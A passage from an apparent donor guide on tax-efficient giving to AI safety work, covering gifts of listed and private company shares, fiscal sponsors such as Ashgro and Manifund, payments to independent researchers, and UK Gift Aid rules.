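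The term c is accurate only if the donor would otherwise have sold the shares and paid the tax. Someone who meant to hold them until death saves less, because heirs can generally sell inherited shares without paying tax on growth during the owner's lifetime. A donor who wants to stay invested in the company can give the old shares and buy new ones with the cash they would have given. They then own the same number of shares, with today's price as the cost for tax purposes.

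### Donors who do not itemise

A donor who takes the standard deduction can't deduct a gift of shares, because the 2026 allowance for non-itemisers covers only cash. They still avoid the capital gains tax, and Kiplinger gives this as a reason to donate shares even in years when they don't itemise.

Suppose the same couple, with no other itemised deductions, gives one fifth of the holding, $10,000 of shares that cost $1,000. They avoid $1,350 of tax, so the price is 0.87. If they gave $10,000 in cash instead, they could deduct the first $2,000, which would save $480, for a price of 0.95. They would do best to give $2,000 in cash directly to a charity and $8,000 in shares, which would save $1,560, for a price of 0.84.

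The couple could also put all $50,000 of shares into a DAF in one year and grant $10,000 a year for five years. They would avoid the same $6,750 of capital gains tax as with five separate gifts of shares, and the large deduction in the first year would save them another $3,912, before the sponsor's fees.

Some donors would not save anything by giving shares instead of cash. In 2026 the capital gains rate is 0% for a single person with taxable income of up to $49,450. A student or junior researcher whose income, including the gain, stays within that limit can sell shares tax-free and give the cash.

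### Making the transfer

The donor should first ask whether the charity takes shares, and get its legal name, EIN and brokerage details. The donor then instructs their broker to move the shares to the charity's account. Most brokers let customers choose which batch of shares to send, and the donor should choose the one with the largest long-term gain. Telling the charity which company's shares to expect, how many and when helps it identify the gift, because shares often arrive without the donor's name.

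A donor who sells the shares first owes tax on the gain, even if the whole amount goes to charity the same day. The charity can sell the shares as soon as it receives them, and most do.

As with cash, the gift counts on the day the donor completes it. If the donor endorses a paper certificate and mails it directly to the charity, the IRS uses the mailing date. If the donor gives the certificate to their own agent or the issuing company for transfer, the gift counts only when the company records the new owner. Electronic transfers between brokers can take days, and longer in late December, so a donor who wants the deduction for 2026 should start by early December.

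The value of the gift is the number of shares times the average of the highest and lowest prices on the delivery date. If 1,000 shares trade between $49.00 and $51.50 that day, the gift is worth $50,250, even if the charity sells them the next morning for $48,000. The delivery date can matter a good deal if the stock is volatile. Shares in Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, began trading on 19 November 2026. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), they closed at $97.17 that day and at $87.64 two sessions later, a difference of $9,530 on 1,000 shares.

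The charity's acknowledgement letter should describe the shares and state whether the donor received anything in return, but it does not have to state the shares' value. A donor who itemises deductions and whose non-cash gifts exceed $500 for the year attaches Form 8283 to the tax return. Ordinary listed shares go in Section A and need no appraisal, however much they are worth. Section B covers most other property worth more than $5,000, and the charity has to sign it.

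### Why small charities use platforms

To accept shares directly, a charity needs a brokerage account, someone with authority to sell, and a way to match anonymous transfers to donors. A research group with five staff and a few gifts of shares a year may not think this worth setting up. Kiplinger notes that some small charities cannot take shares, and recommends using a DAF instead. The DAF's sponsor receives and sells the shares, and the charity gets a cash grant.

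Donation platforms do much the same without requiring the donor to open a DAF. Every.org, for example, is an American charity that takes the shares, sells them and grants the money to the organisation the donor picked, so the tax receipt comes from Every.org.

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, relies on intermediaries of this kind. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) tells American donors that they can give shares through Giving What We Can or Every.org, or recommend a grant from a DAF. Forethought prefers Every.org for American gifts above $100,000, and asks anyone who wants to give more than $20,000 by another method to get in touch. The page does not list a Forethought brokerage account.

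An intermediary's fee is unlikely to outweigh the advantage of giving shares. For the couple in the table, selling the shares and giving cash directly would be cheaper only if a platform kept more than 17% of the money. A DAF makes more sense for a donor who wants to support several charities, since one transfer of shares can fund all the grants.

### Private company shares

Many potential AI safety donors work at AI companies, and much of their wealth is in their employers' shares. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its staff can usually sell only in a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares at a set price during a fixed period. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). Webrazzi's *OpenAI, çalışanların elindeki 7 milyar dolarlık hisseyi satın aldı* (2026) reported that OpenAI bought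 another $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in August, at a company valuation of $852 billion. Donors who sold in these rounds already owe tax on the sale, so the left-hand column of the table applies to them.

OpenAI is still private. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a listing earlier in the year, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) now gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date. An employee who wants to give shares before then faces several obstacles that owners of listed shares don't.

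An employee who wants to donate shares in a private company first needs the company's consent, because such companies generally restrict who can own their shares. The employee also needs a charity willing to hold shares it may not be able to sell for years. Few small charities would agree to that, but some large DAF sponsors consider private shares case by case. Stock options and unvested shares normally can't be donated.

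The employee also needs a qualified appraisal if the deduction is more than $10,000. An independent appraiser must value the shares no earlier than 60 days before the gift, and the employee must have the report by the due date of the tax return, including extensions. The price in the last tender offer is evidence of the shares' value but does not determine it. OpenAI's August buyback valued the company at $852 billion, while EconoTimes reports that its current fundraising targets a valuation of $1.25 trillion, almost 50% higher. Appraisals can cost thousands of dollars, which makes small gifts impractical.

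The most expensive mistake is to give shares after a sale is agreed. If an employee accepts a tender offer and then transfers the shares to a DAF before the money arrives, the IRS can treat the employee as the real seller and tax them on the gain. In *Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023), the US Tax Court taxed a shareholder on the gain from private company shares given to a DAF two days before the sale of the company closed. The court also disallowed a deduction of about $3.3 million because the appraisal did not meet the rules. No fixed number of days makes a gift safe. The gift is safer if the employee completes it before committing to sell, while the deal could still fall through, and leaves the DAF sponsor free to decide whether to sell. DAFgiving360 warns against any arrangement that would legally oblige the charity to sell.

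A listing eventually removes some of these problems. Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83, and most existing holders then entered a lock-up of up to 180 days. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Once the restrictions end, ordinary employees can give the shares like any other listed stock, without an appraisal. Directors, senior officers and large shareholders may still need the company's approval. An appraiser may have to value shares below the market price if they are given while resale restrictions remain.

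The tax benefit for employees also depends on when they acquired the shares for tax purposes. Many start-ups pay staff in units that become shares only when the company lists. Staff owe income tax on the value at that point, so the shares start with no untaxed gain, and the one-year holding period begins then. Giving them straight after the lock-up would be little better than giving cash, while shares from options exercised years earlier could be almost entirely gain.

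Anthropic's matching programme can matter far more than any of the tax rules. Canelakes reports that the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge, and about half of the staff take part. If the match goes to the same charity, a 3-for-1 match lowers the price of giving from 0.63 to about 0.16. The IRS allows no deduction for a pledge until the donor makes the gift. The seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge that the company's own filing describes as revocable, and they will get no tax relief until they transfer shares.

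The 30% ceiling limits the relief on very large gifts. Suppose an engineer with a steady AGI of $400,000 gives $1 million of shares to a DAF. The engineer can deduct at most $120,000 a year, or $720,000 over six years, and the remaining $280,000 of the deduction expires. They could lose less of the deduction by spreading the gifts over several years, or by giving in a year when they also sell a large block of shares and their AGI is much higher.

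Wealthy donors sometimes prefer a private foundation to a DAF because they can control it themselves. But if they give it private company shares, they usually lose most of the deduction, because it is limited to what they paid. An OpenAI employee who paid $5,000 for shares now worth $50,000 could deduct $50,000, before the floor, for a gift to a DAF but only $5,000 for a gift to a typical private foundation. Such gifts to a foundation also have a lower ceiling, 20% of AGI. The IRS makes an exception for shares with readily available market prices, which donors can generally deduct at full value as long as the donor's family has not given the foundation more than 10% of the company's stock. An employee who still wants to use a foundation may therefore do better to wait until the company is listed and the shares are free of restrictions.

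## Funding projects and people who have no charity of their own

Every method described so far ends with a payment to a charity, so none of them works for an independent researcher or an unregistered team. A donor who sends them money directly gets no deduction, and a DAF sponsor will refuse to pay an individual because section 4966 taxes such grants. Many of these researchers and teams therefore work through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that accepts the money, supervises how they spend it and typically keeps 5% to 15%.

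Any 501(c)(3) organisation can be a fiscal sponsor. The IRS defines DAFs but not fiscal sponsorship, and its annual return for charities has no question about sponsorship, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise*. The 100 sponsors that answered a survey in 2022 and 2023 managed more than $2.6 billion for over 12,000 projects, but nobody knows how many other sponsors there are.

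### Two forms of sponsorship

American sponsors label their arrangements with letters from a standard handbook, *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways to Do It Right*. Most AI safety projects that have a sponsor use Model A, in which the project is legally part of the sponsor. In Model C, the project stays separate and the sponsor makes grants to it.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project |
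| Who owns the work | The sponsor, unless the agreement gives it to the project | Usually the project |
| Who bears liability | The sponsor | The project for its own acts, the sponsor for supervising the grant |
| Who reports to the IRS | The sponsor, which includes the project in its own return | The project files its own returns, and the sponsor reports the grant |
| What the project owes the sponsor | Budgets, receipts and compliance with its policies | Reports on how it spent each grant |

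Superbloom, which sponsors technology projects, states in its *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) that the sponsor owns all intellectual property a Model A project creates unless a written agreement provides otherwise. A research team that builds a dataset or an evaluation tool should settle ownership before it starts, because it may later want to leave the sponsor and take its work with it.

Model A suits people who want a salary and no administration. The sponsor can run payroll, buy insurance and provide benefits, according to NYLPI's *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), a guide by public-interest lawyers in New York. Model C suits a group that already has a company or a foreign nonprofit and wants to keep it. The group takes on more work and may owe tax on the grants if it has no tax exemption.

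Donors sometimes confuse sponsored projects with DAFs (Njideaka, 2025, *DAFs vs. FSPs*). A sponsored project does the charitable work itself, unlike a DAF, and can receive a grant from a DAF through its sponsor.

### What a donor can ask for

The 1968 IRS ruling that sponsors rely on protects only the sponsoring charity's tax exemption. For the donor's deduction, it refers to the earlier rulings on gifts that end up abroad, so the same test of discretion and control applies.

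Donors can still name a project. Under Model A, a gift marked for a project pays for one of the sponsor's own activities, much like a gift to a university for its physics department. Under Model C, the sponsor should have approved the project before raising money for it, and must be free to withhold the grant. In both cases, the sponsor decides what happens to the money if the project collapses, and the donor can't get it back.

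Naming a person in a gift is riskier than naming a project. In a 1962 ruling on a church's fund for missionaries, the IRS treated gifts earmarked for one missionary as gifts to that person, which are not deductible. It allowed the deduction if the donor meant the gift for the organisation and the organisation kept discretion and control. Many AI safety projects consist of one researcher, so whether a gift is deductible can depend on the sponsor's conduct. It is safer for a donor to write "for the interpretability project" and leave the researcher's pay to the sponsor.

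A sponsor that approves every project without checks can lose its tax-exempt status. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201539032* (2015) revoked the exemption of an organisation that had no written applications, no progress or financial reports, and no procedure for recovering misspent funds. The IRS concluded that the organisation was acting as a conduit, and gifts to it stopped being deductible. Donors who gave before the IRS announced such a revocation can generally keep their deductions if they relied in good faith on the IRS's search tool.

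### Following $10,000 from a DAF

Suppose a donor has $10,000 in a DAF and wants it to support an independent AI safety researcher whose project has a Model A sponsor.

1. The donor has already taken the deduction. At the illustrative DAF fee used earlier, a year's delay would cost $100, but this example assumes that $10,000 remains.
2. The donor recommends a grant to the fiscal sponsor and writes the project's name in the purpose field.
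3. The DAF sponsor checks the fiscal sponsor's status and sends it the $10,000.
4. The fiscal sponsor takes its fee and credits the rest to the project's balance. It should already have a signed sponsorship agreement, a description of the charitable purpose and a budget.
5. The fiscal sponsor pays the researcher through its payroll, or pays the project's bills against invoices and receipts.

The figures in the table apply if all the money goes on salary and the researcher is in the 22% federal tax bracket, which in 2026 covers taxable income between $50,400 and $105,700 for a single person.

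| | 5% sponsor fee | 10% sponsor fee |
|---|---|---|
| Grant from the DAF | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee | $500 | $1,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax (7.65%) | $675 | $640 |
| Gross salary | $8,825 | $8,360 |
| Employee's payroll tax (7.65%) | $675 | $640 |
| Federal income tax (22%) | $1,942 | $1,839 |
| Reaches the researcher's bank account | $6,208 | $5,881 |

State income tax and health insurance would reduce this further. But the fee is the only cost of sponsorship, because the same taxes apply to any American salary. If the researcher needs computing time instead of pay, the sponsor can spend the whole $9,000 or $9,500 on it.

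### Sponsors that take AI safety projects

Fees are percentages of different things, and some sponsors do far more for the money than others.

| Sponsor | Fee | Who it suits, and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Typically 5–10% of project revenue | AI safety projects that are small or possibly temporary |
| Manifund | 5% of donations | Individuals and early projects that need a grant, not an employer |
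| Players Philanthropy Fund | 6% of deposits | Projects of almost any kind with a budget of at least $30,000 a year; $5,000 opening deposit |
| Anti Entropy (SparkWell) | 7% of funds raised | Projects that will become independent within 24 months |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | Projects that spend at least $100,000 a year and start within six months |
| Rethink Priorities | Typically from 14% | Larger projects that want hiring and operations help |
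| BERI | No published rate | Mainly research groups at universities |

Ashgro is the obvious first choice for a lone researcher with a grant. Ashgro's *FAQs* describe Model A sponsorship, in which the project lead becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries. As a 501(c)(3) charity, it can't support election candidates, and it limits how much its projects can lobby on legislation, which matters to policy groups.

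Ashgro also appears often in the grant lists of larger funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the charity that receives the money for each project backed by Jaan Tallinn, a major AI safety donor. It lists Ashgro for all or part of eight recommendations, worth about $1.6 million, including AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. It lists Players Philanthropy Fund for three projects. A small donor can use the list to find out where to send a cheque, though projects can change sponsors.

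Some charities on the list host projects without advertising it much. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, received the money for AI Lab Watch and for research led by John Wentworth, who has no charity of his own.

Players Philanthropy Fund is a generalist fiscal sponsor with about 600 projects. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Players Philanthropy Fund* says it offers both Model A and Model C. Players Philanthropy Fund's *How to Partner* gives a minimum opening deposit of $30,000, and a project that just meets it would pay $1,800 a year. The fund's staff probably have no views on interpretability research, which a project might consider an advantage.

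SparkWell sponsors projects temporarily. Anti Entropy's *Accelerate your nonprofit’s path to impact* describes tracks of 6, 12 or 24 months, after which the project becomes an independent organisation. This makes SparkWell a poor fit for a researcher who wants to work alone indefinitely.

Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* promises a decision within two weeks of an introductory call, but Convergence takes few projects and looks for ones with strong funding prospects. Convergence charges its fee on money spent, while SparkWell charges on money raised. If a project raises $150,000 and spends $100,000 in its first year, Convergence would charge about $7,000 that year and SparkWell $10,500. The total fees would be about equal if the project later spent the remaining money.

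Rethink Priorities charges at least twice as much as the cheapest sponsors, but its staff also recruit employees, arrange visas and run events. According to its *Special Projects*, it had received 195 expressions of interest and supported 15 projects by the end of 2025. Those projects spent $19.7 million in total, or about $1.3 million each on average. A researcher with a $40,000 grant needs a different kind of service.

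BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, mainly helps academics get around slow university administration. In an older call for applications, it offered university groups free help with tasks such as buying equipment and hiring research support. In 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries and over $8.26 million in grants the year before. It was also hiring a deputy director whose duties included fiscal sponsorship.

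All seven sponsors seem to be taking on new work, although Convergence and Rethink Priorities are clearly selective. *Founder Toolkit* (2026), a directory last updated in March, lists most of them, along with two lesser-known sponsors, Beacon and the AI Alignment Foundation. A donor usually doesn't choose the sponsor, but can ask a project what share of donations its sponsor keeps and whether that share is negotiable for a large gift.

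An organisation that expects to receive no more than $50,000 a year can usually apply for its own charitable status instead, using a short IRS form with a $275 fee. A sponsor that charges 7% would take up to $3,500 a year from a group that size. But the application can take months, and the founders then have to run a board, keep accounts and file returns themselves, so a sponsor is probably worth the fee for a one-year project.

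### Paying an individual through a charity

A charity can pay a person without losing its exemption, as long as it can prove the payment serves its charitable purpose. It can hire the person as an employee, as Ashgro does, pay them as a contractor for defined work, or give them a grant or stipend for their own project. The IRS expects the charity to record who received each grant, the amount, the purpose, how it chose the recipient, and any connection the recipient has to its officers or donors.

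Manifund mostly uses grants. It is a website where people post proposals and donors fund them, and its legal name, which a DAF donor may need to search for, is Manifold for Charity. The procedure in Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* has three stages:

- A donor who has already given money suggests a posted proposal. Alternatively, one of Manifund's regrantors, people with AI safety expertise and a budget to allocate, recommends a grant.
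- The recipient signs an agreement to use the money only for charitable purposes and to stay out of political campaigns. In almost all cases they also agree not to lobby.
- Manifund reviews the grant to check that it is legal, benefits the public and fits its mission.

American donors can deduct their gifts, according to Manifund's *Ways to give*. Donors who let a regrantor choose the grants cannot veto them. Manifund charges a 5% fee to cover its operations, which it prefers to separate fundraising because donors' willingness to pay shows whether they value the service.

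The advantage is clearest for donors whose money is already in a donor-advised fund. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* notes that many of its favorite grants go to people or groups outside any charity, for travel, career changes or early research, and that these recipients would otherwise each have to find their own sponsor. In 2026 Manifund offered to handle the agreements and payments for people who give at least $50,000 and want to pick the recipients themselves. Manifund also makes loans and investments. One donor used it to lend $400,000 to the research lab Ink & Switch. Loan repayments generally go back to the donor's Manifund account, where they can fund something else.

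These accounts are much like DAFs, since Manifund tracks each donor's contribution and lets the donor suggest where it goes. If the IRS classified them as DAFs, Manifund would owe the 20% tax on grants from them to individuals. Manifund contrasts its service with DAFs, but the proposed regulations that might settle the matter are not final. Anyone about to commit $50,000 should ask how Manifund classifies the account.

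Payments abroad need more paperwork. In Manifold for Charity's *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, undated working notes that seem to come from Manifund's early days, staff concluded that they would have to write down why a grant was charitable, not just judge it so privately, and that foreign recipients would have to track their spending. They also had doubts about sponsoring another fund, because Manifund's own bookkeeping was still loose. Manifund's practices may well have changed since, but a donor could reasonably ask any young sponsor about the same issues.

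The charity's tax exemption doesn't extend to the people it pays. An employee pays income and payroll tax as usual, while an American contractor pays income tax plus both halves of payroll tax, as self-employment tax. Before deducting any business expenses, a contractor in the 22% bracket would keep about $6,215 of $9,500, almost exactly what the employee in the table keeps.

A grant to an independent researcher is normally taxable income too. It may be free of self-employment tax if the researcher owes no services and isn't carrying on a business, and they would then keep $7,410 of the $9,500. That is hard to argue for someone who lives on research grants year after year, and the researcher should get advice before relying on it. Students working towards a degree pay tax on the part of a fellowship that covers rent, but not on the part that covers tuition or required fees and books. Foreign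 researchers who do the work outside the United States generally owe tax only at home.

Most grants and contractor payments come with no tax withheld, so a researcher who receives $40,000 in January and spends all of it by December will have none of it left to pay the tax due the following April.

### An ordinary gift

The donor could also just give the researcher money. According to the IRS, the donor can't deduct this, even if the money goes through a personal fundraising account. But the researcher owes no income tax on a true gift, which can outweigh the lost deduction.

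If a donor in the 24% bracket gets full marginal relief, sending $10,000 through a DAF and a sponsor that charges 5% costs the donor $7,600 after tax. The researcher takes home $6,208. A personal gift of $6,208 would leave the researcher with the same amount and cost the donor $1,392 less.

But if the researcher earns too little to owe income tax, the sponsored $10,000 yields $8,150 after payroll taxes, at the same $7,600 cost to the donor. If it pays for computing time instead, it yields $9,500. So direct gifts are often a cheaper way to cover a taxpaying researcher's living costs, while sponsors are better for project expenses. A donor who takes the standard deduction has even more reason to give directly. The comparison leaves out the health insurance and Social Security credits that may come with a job at a sponsor.

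Money given directly to a researcher has to be a real gift, or the researcher may owe tax on it. In *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960), the US Supreme Court described a gift as coming from "detached and disinterested generosity". Helping a friend through a career change easily fits that description. A donor who invites proposals, picks the best and requires monthly reports looks more like a customer or a funder. A charity is a better choice for donors who want that much say over the work.

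Donors rarely owe gift tax. In 2026 a person can give up to $19,000 to each recipient without reporting it, and a married couple can give $38,000 between them. Above that, the donor files a gift tax return and uses up some of a lifetime exemption of $15 million. A donor who gave a researcher $60,000 to live on for a year would report $41,000 and almost certainly owe no gift tax. These gifts do not reduce the donor's income tax.

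### How sponsorship fails

A sponsored project depends on an organisation it doesn't control. Under Model A, the sponsor owns the project's bank balance and employs its staff, so if the sponsor closes, the project has to find a new legal home quickly.

More than 600 groups lost their sponsor in 2024. On 28 February the Open Collective Foundation, an American sponsor popular with small community groups, announced that it would dissolve, and its sponsorship ended on 30 September. Strode (2024), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, explained that the foundation had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to support that growth, and could not afford to fix the problem. Some groups moved to other sponsors or set up their own charities, but Acuay and Westdijk (2024), in *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors*, acknowledged that many had to shut down.

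That closure was orderly. If a sponsor ran out of money without warning, its creditors might try to claim funds that donors had intended for projects. A project with a large balance should ask whether its sponsor keeps restricted money separate and publishes audited accounts.

The break-up of Effective Ventures was slower. This pair of British and American charities housed several well-known organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some of their money came from people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The head of the American charity from January 2023 later described the work as trying to "recover and reform" Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* then announced that its organisations would become independent. Giving What We Can left on 31 August 2024, and the careers adviser 80,000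 Hours has also left. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) says that the centre was still part of Effective Ventures at the start of 2026 and that the process had taken longer than planned.

When a project leaves its sponsor, its legal name and EIN change, and a standing order or recurring DAF grant may keep going to the old sponsor. Donors should check the name and EIN on their recurring gifts at least once a year.

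Even a fund with rich backers can lose its host. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists paid for the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute managed. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was winding down. The companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, then took over the fund, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A three-person project without such a body would have had a harder time finding a new host.

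More often, a project never gets a sponsor. The figures from Rethink Priorities work out to one supported project for every 13 expressions of interest, although some applicants probably withdrew or went elsewhere. Minimum budgets exclude other projects. A researcher in Nicaragua had won a $500 Manifund grant for a project, but another sponsor, Social Good Fund, would not accept the project without a US resident as co-signer. The researcher resorted to a public appeal, *Seeking US-based co-signer for fiscal sponsorship*.

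Sponsors can also be slow. In advice for founders choosing a sponsor, Paris (2025) warns that a sponsor may charge excessive fees, process donations slowly and have too few staff. There are no good figures on how common these problems are. Manifund advertises grants in days instead of weeks, but a researcher who needs money soon would learn more by asking two or three of a sponsor's current projects how long their last payment took.

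Jaeson Booker, a software engineer and AI safety researcher, planned a charity called the AI Safety Research Fund, which would raise money from people outside the usual AI safety circles and make small grants to new researchers. According to the fund, Anti Entropy agreed to sponsor it on the condition that it first raise some money. The fund needed at least $25,000 in pledges to begin operating, and hoped to make its first grants in September 2025. It invited donors who preferred to wait for charitable status to pledge in the meantime. But that status depended on the sponsorship, so if enough donors had waited for it before paying, the fund could not have met Anti Entropy's condition.

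Anti Entropy's condition was reasonable, since a sponsor does much of its work before the first donation arrives, and a 7% share of donations brings in no money until then. The fund also had trouble persuading people that it was needed. In comments on its page, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda asked why donors should use it instead of giving to research organisations or existing funds. Another commenter, Ryan Kidd, suggested that Booker first build a track record as a regrantor at Manifund, which would not have required a new sponsor.

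Giving through a fund inside a sponsor can also mean paying two fees. If Anti Entropy took 7% of a $1,000 gift and the fund granted the rest to a researcher at Ashgro, which took another 5% to 10%, the project would receive between $837 and $884. If the donor gave the $1,000 directly to Ashgro, the project would receive $900 to $950.

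## Giving from the United Kingdom

British tax relief on donations is simpler than American relief and often more generous. It applies from the first pound, because there is no floor and no standard deduction to exceed. But only gifts to UK charities qualify, and many of the AI safety groups and nearly all of the fiscal sponsors described above are American. A British donor who wants relief on a gift to one of them needs a UK charity willing to pass the money on. On small gifts, that charity's fee can cancel out the relief.

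### How Gift Aid works

The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), treats a gift as money on which the donor has already paid 20% tax. A gift of £1,000 therefore counts as £1,250 before tax, and the charity receives the £250 difference as a 25% top-up.

1. The donor gives the charity a declaration. According to HMRC's *Chapter 3*, the detailed guidance on Gift Aid, it must state the donor's name and home address, name the charity, identify the gifts it covers and confirm that they are Gift Aid donations. One declaration can cover all future gifts to that charity, and gifts from the previous four years.
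2. The charity claims the top-up from HMRC.
3. A donor who pays tax above 20% claims the rest personally, on a tax return or by asking HMRC to change their tax code.

For the third step, HMRC widens the donor's basic-rate band by £1,250, so up to £1,250 of income is taxed at 20% instead of 40%. This saves £250, but only if the donor has at least £1,250 of income in the 40% band. Someone who earns £50,770, £500 above the 2026/27 threshold, would save only £100. Scottish taxpayers who pay more than 20% claim the difference between their own rate and 20%.

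The table shows a £1,000 gift in 2026/27.

| Donor | Charity receives | Donor saves | Cost to donor | Price of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rate (20%) | £1,250 | £0 | £1,000 | 0.80 |
| Higher rate (40%) | £1,250 | £250 | £750 | 0.60 |
| Salary of £102,000 | £1,250 | £500 | £500 | 0.40 |
| Additional rate (45%) | £1,250 | £312.50 | £687.50 | 0.55 |

The donor on £102,000 does best because of the personal allowance, the first £12,570 of income, on which most people pay no tax. A taxpayer loses £1 of the allowance for every £2 of income above £100,000, and has none left at £125,140. Income for this purpose excludes charitable gifts and the Gift Aid on them, so the £1,000 gift lowers this donor's income by £1,250, to £100,750. This restores £625 of the allowance, which saves another £250 in tax at 40%.

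Parents near this threshold can gain even more, because a family loses Tax-Free Childcare, worth up to £2,000 a year per child, if either parent's income exceeds £100,000 by the same measure. A gift of £1,600 would bring the donor on £102,000 down to £100,000 at a net cost of £800, so a parent with large nursery bills could be better off after giving.

The donor must owe at least as much income tax or capital gains tax for the year as charities claim on the donor's gifts. HMRC gives the example of someone who wins £10,000 in a competition and gives away £2,400. The charities claim £600, but the donor has paid only £250 of tax that year and owes HMRC the other £350. A doctoral student who lives on a tax-free stipend and has no other income should not sign a Gift Aid declaration.

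A donor can carry back a gift, which means treating it as if they had made it in the previous tax year. HMRC's *HS342 Charitable giving (2026)* allows this for gifts made between 6 April 2026 and the day the donor files their 2025/26 return, which for most online filers is due by 31 January 2027. HMRC accepts the claim only in the original return, not in an amended one. Carry-back mainly helps people whose income has fallen. If someone paid tax at 40% last year but pays only 20% now, carrying back a £1,000 gift saves them £250.

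### Payroll giving and shares

Under payroll giving, the employer takes the gift out of the donor's salary before income tax. NPT UK's *Donor-Advised Fund FAQs* puts the cost of a £1,000 gift at £600 for a 40% taxpayer and £550 for a 45% taxpayer, the same as under Gift Aid. The charity can't claim Gift Aid on top. The donor gets all the relief at once without filling in a form, which suits higher-rate taxpayers who tend to forget to do so. The employer has to offer a scheme, though. Giving What We Can accepts payroll gifts and divides them as the donor chooses.

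A donor who gives listed shares to charity deducts their full market value from taxable income and pays no capital gains tax on the growth. HMRC applies both reliefs to shares on recognised stock exchanges and the smaller AIM market, and to most investment funds. The charity gets no top-up, because all the relief goes to the donor.

Suppose a higher-rate taxpayer owns shares worth £10,000 that cost £4,000, has already used their tax-free allowance for gains, and would pay 24% tax on the £6,000 gain. Selling the shares would leave £8,560. If the donor gives this cash, the charity receives £10,700 with Gift Aid and the donor claims back £2,140, so each pound the charity receives costs the donor £0.60. If the donor gives the shares instead, they save £4,000 of income tax, and the cost per pound falls to £0.46. This assumes that at least £10,000 of their income falls in the 40% band.

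Unlike American donors, British donors don't have to hold the shares for a year before giving them. But donors get no income tax relief on shares in private companies, only the exemption from capital gains tax, so an OpenAI employee in London has good reason to wait until the company lists before donating shares. Cryptocurrency does not count as money for Gift Aid, so a donor has to sell it before making a Gift Aid donation, and may owe tax on the gain.

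### Only UK charities qualify

Donors get no UK tax relief on gifts made directly to American or European organisations. The government allowed relief on gifts to European organisations for a time, but never on gifts to American ones.

For most of the twentieth century, donors could claim tax relief only on gifts to British charities. Other European countries had similar rules until the European Court of Justice held that they restricted the free movement of capital. *Spring Budget 2023* (2023), by the law firm Withers, explains that Parliament responded in 2010 by extending the reliefs to charities elsewhere in the European Union, and later to those in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

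HMRC recognised only about 20 foreign charities in more than a decade. It required each applicant to show that it would only ever be able to do what an English charity could. According to HMRC's *Restriction of charitable reliefs to UK Charities* (2023), only about ten of the recognised charities claimed Gift Aid, for a combined total of less than £500,000 a year.

The government ended the arrangement on 15 March 2023 for new applicants and in April 2024 for charities that had already claimed relief. HMRC estimated that about 2,000 higher-rate taxpayers would lose relief and that the Treasury would eventually gain £10 million a year. This gain is at least 20 times the Gift Aid these charities had been claiming, so most of it presumably came from other reliefs. As Withers points out, donors could claim relief on gifts to an eligible European charity even if HMRC had never formally recognised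 it, so the real total is hard to know.

The change probably cost AI safety groups very little. American organisations had never qualified, and European ones would have faced the same narrow test. Campaign groups would have found that test especially hard to pass, because English law does not let a charity exist mainly to change government policy.

A UK charity may still spend its money anywhere in the world. *International Giving* (2025), a donor guide by the law firm Mills & Reeve, describes three lawful ways to give abroad: through an existing UK charity that works overseas, a DAF that makes foreign grants, or a new UK grant-making charity. The firm says donors can make a gift conditional on its supporting a particular overseas project, which seems more relaxed than the American rule. Withers is more cautious about charities set up to support one foreign organisation. It says such a charity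 must be independent and keep discretion and control over the money. A donor can safely name a project, but should expect the charity to be able to refuse.

### Three ways to reach an AI safety group

**Giving What We Can** is the cheapest and easiest way to give to the organisations it supports. The donor picks a recipient on its website and opts in to Gift Aid, which Giving What We Can claims and passes on. Its guide for British donors, *Tax-deductibility and maximising donations*, mentions no fee or minimum gift.

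Both Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which researches worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, send small British donors to Giving What We Can's platform instead of processing the gifts themselves. Donors can pay by card, bank transfer or direct debit. Giving shares is harder, because Forethought offers that option only to Americans and Giving What We Can asks British donors to contact its support team. The platform also doesn't cover CLR's grantmaking fund, and CLR asks on its *Donate* page that anyone who wants to support the fund arrange the gift with CLR directly.

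The main limitation is the choice of recipients. Lightcone Infrastructure, the American charity that runs LessWrong, asked Giving What We Can to include it during Lightcone's fundraiser in the winter of 2024–25, but Giving What We Can was still separating from Effective Ventures and was not taking new organisations. Lightcone also looked for another way to help small British donors, but found none that would take less than 40 hours to set up.

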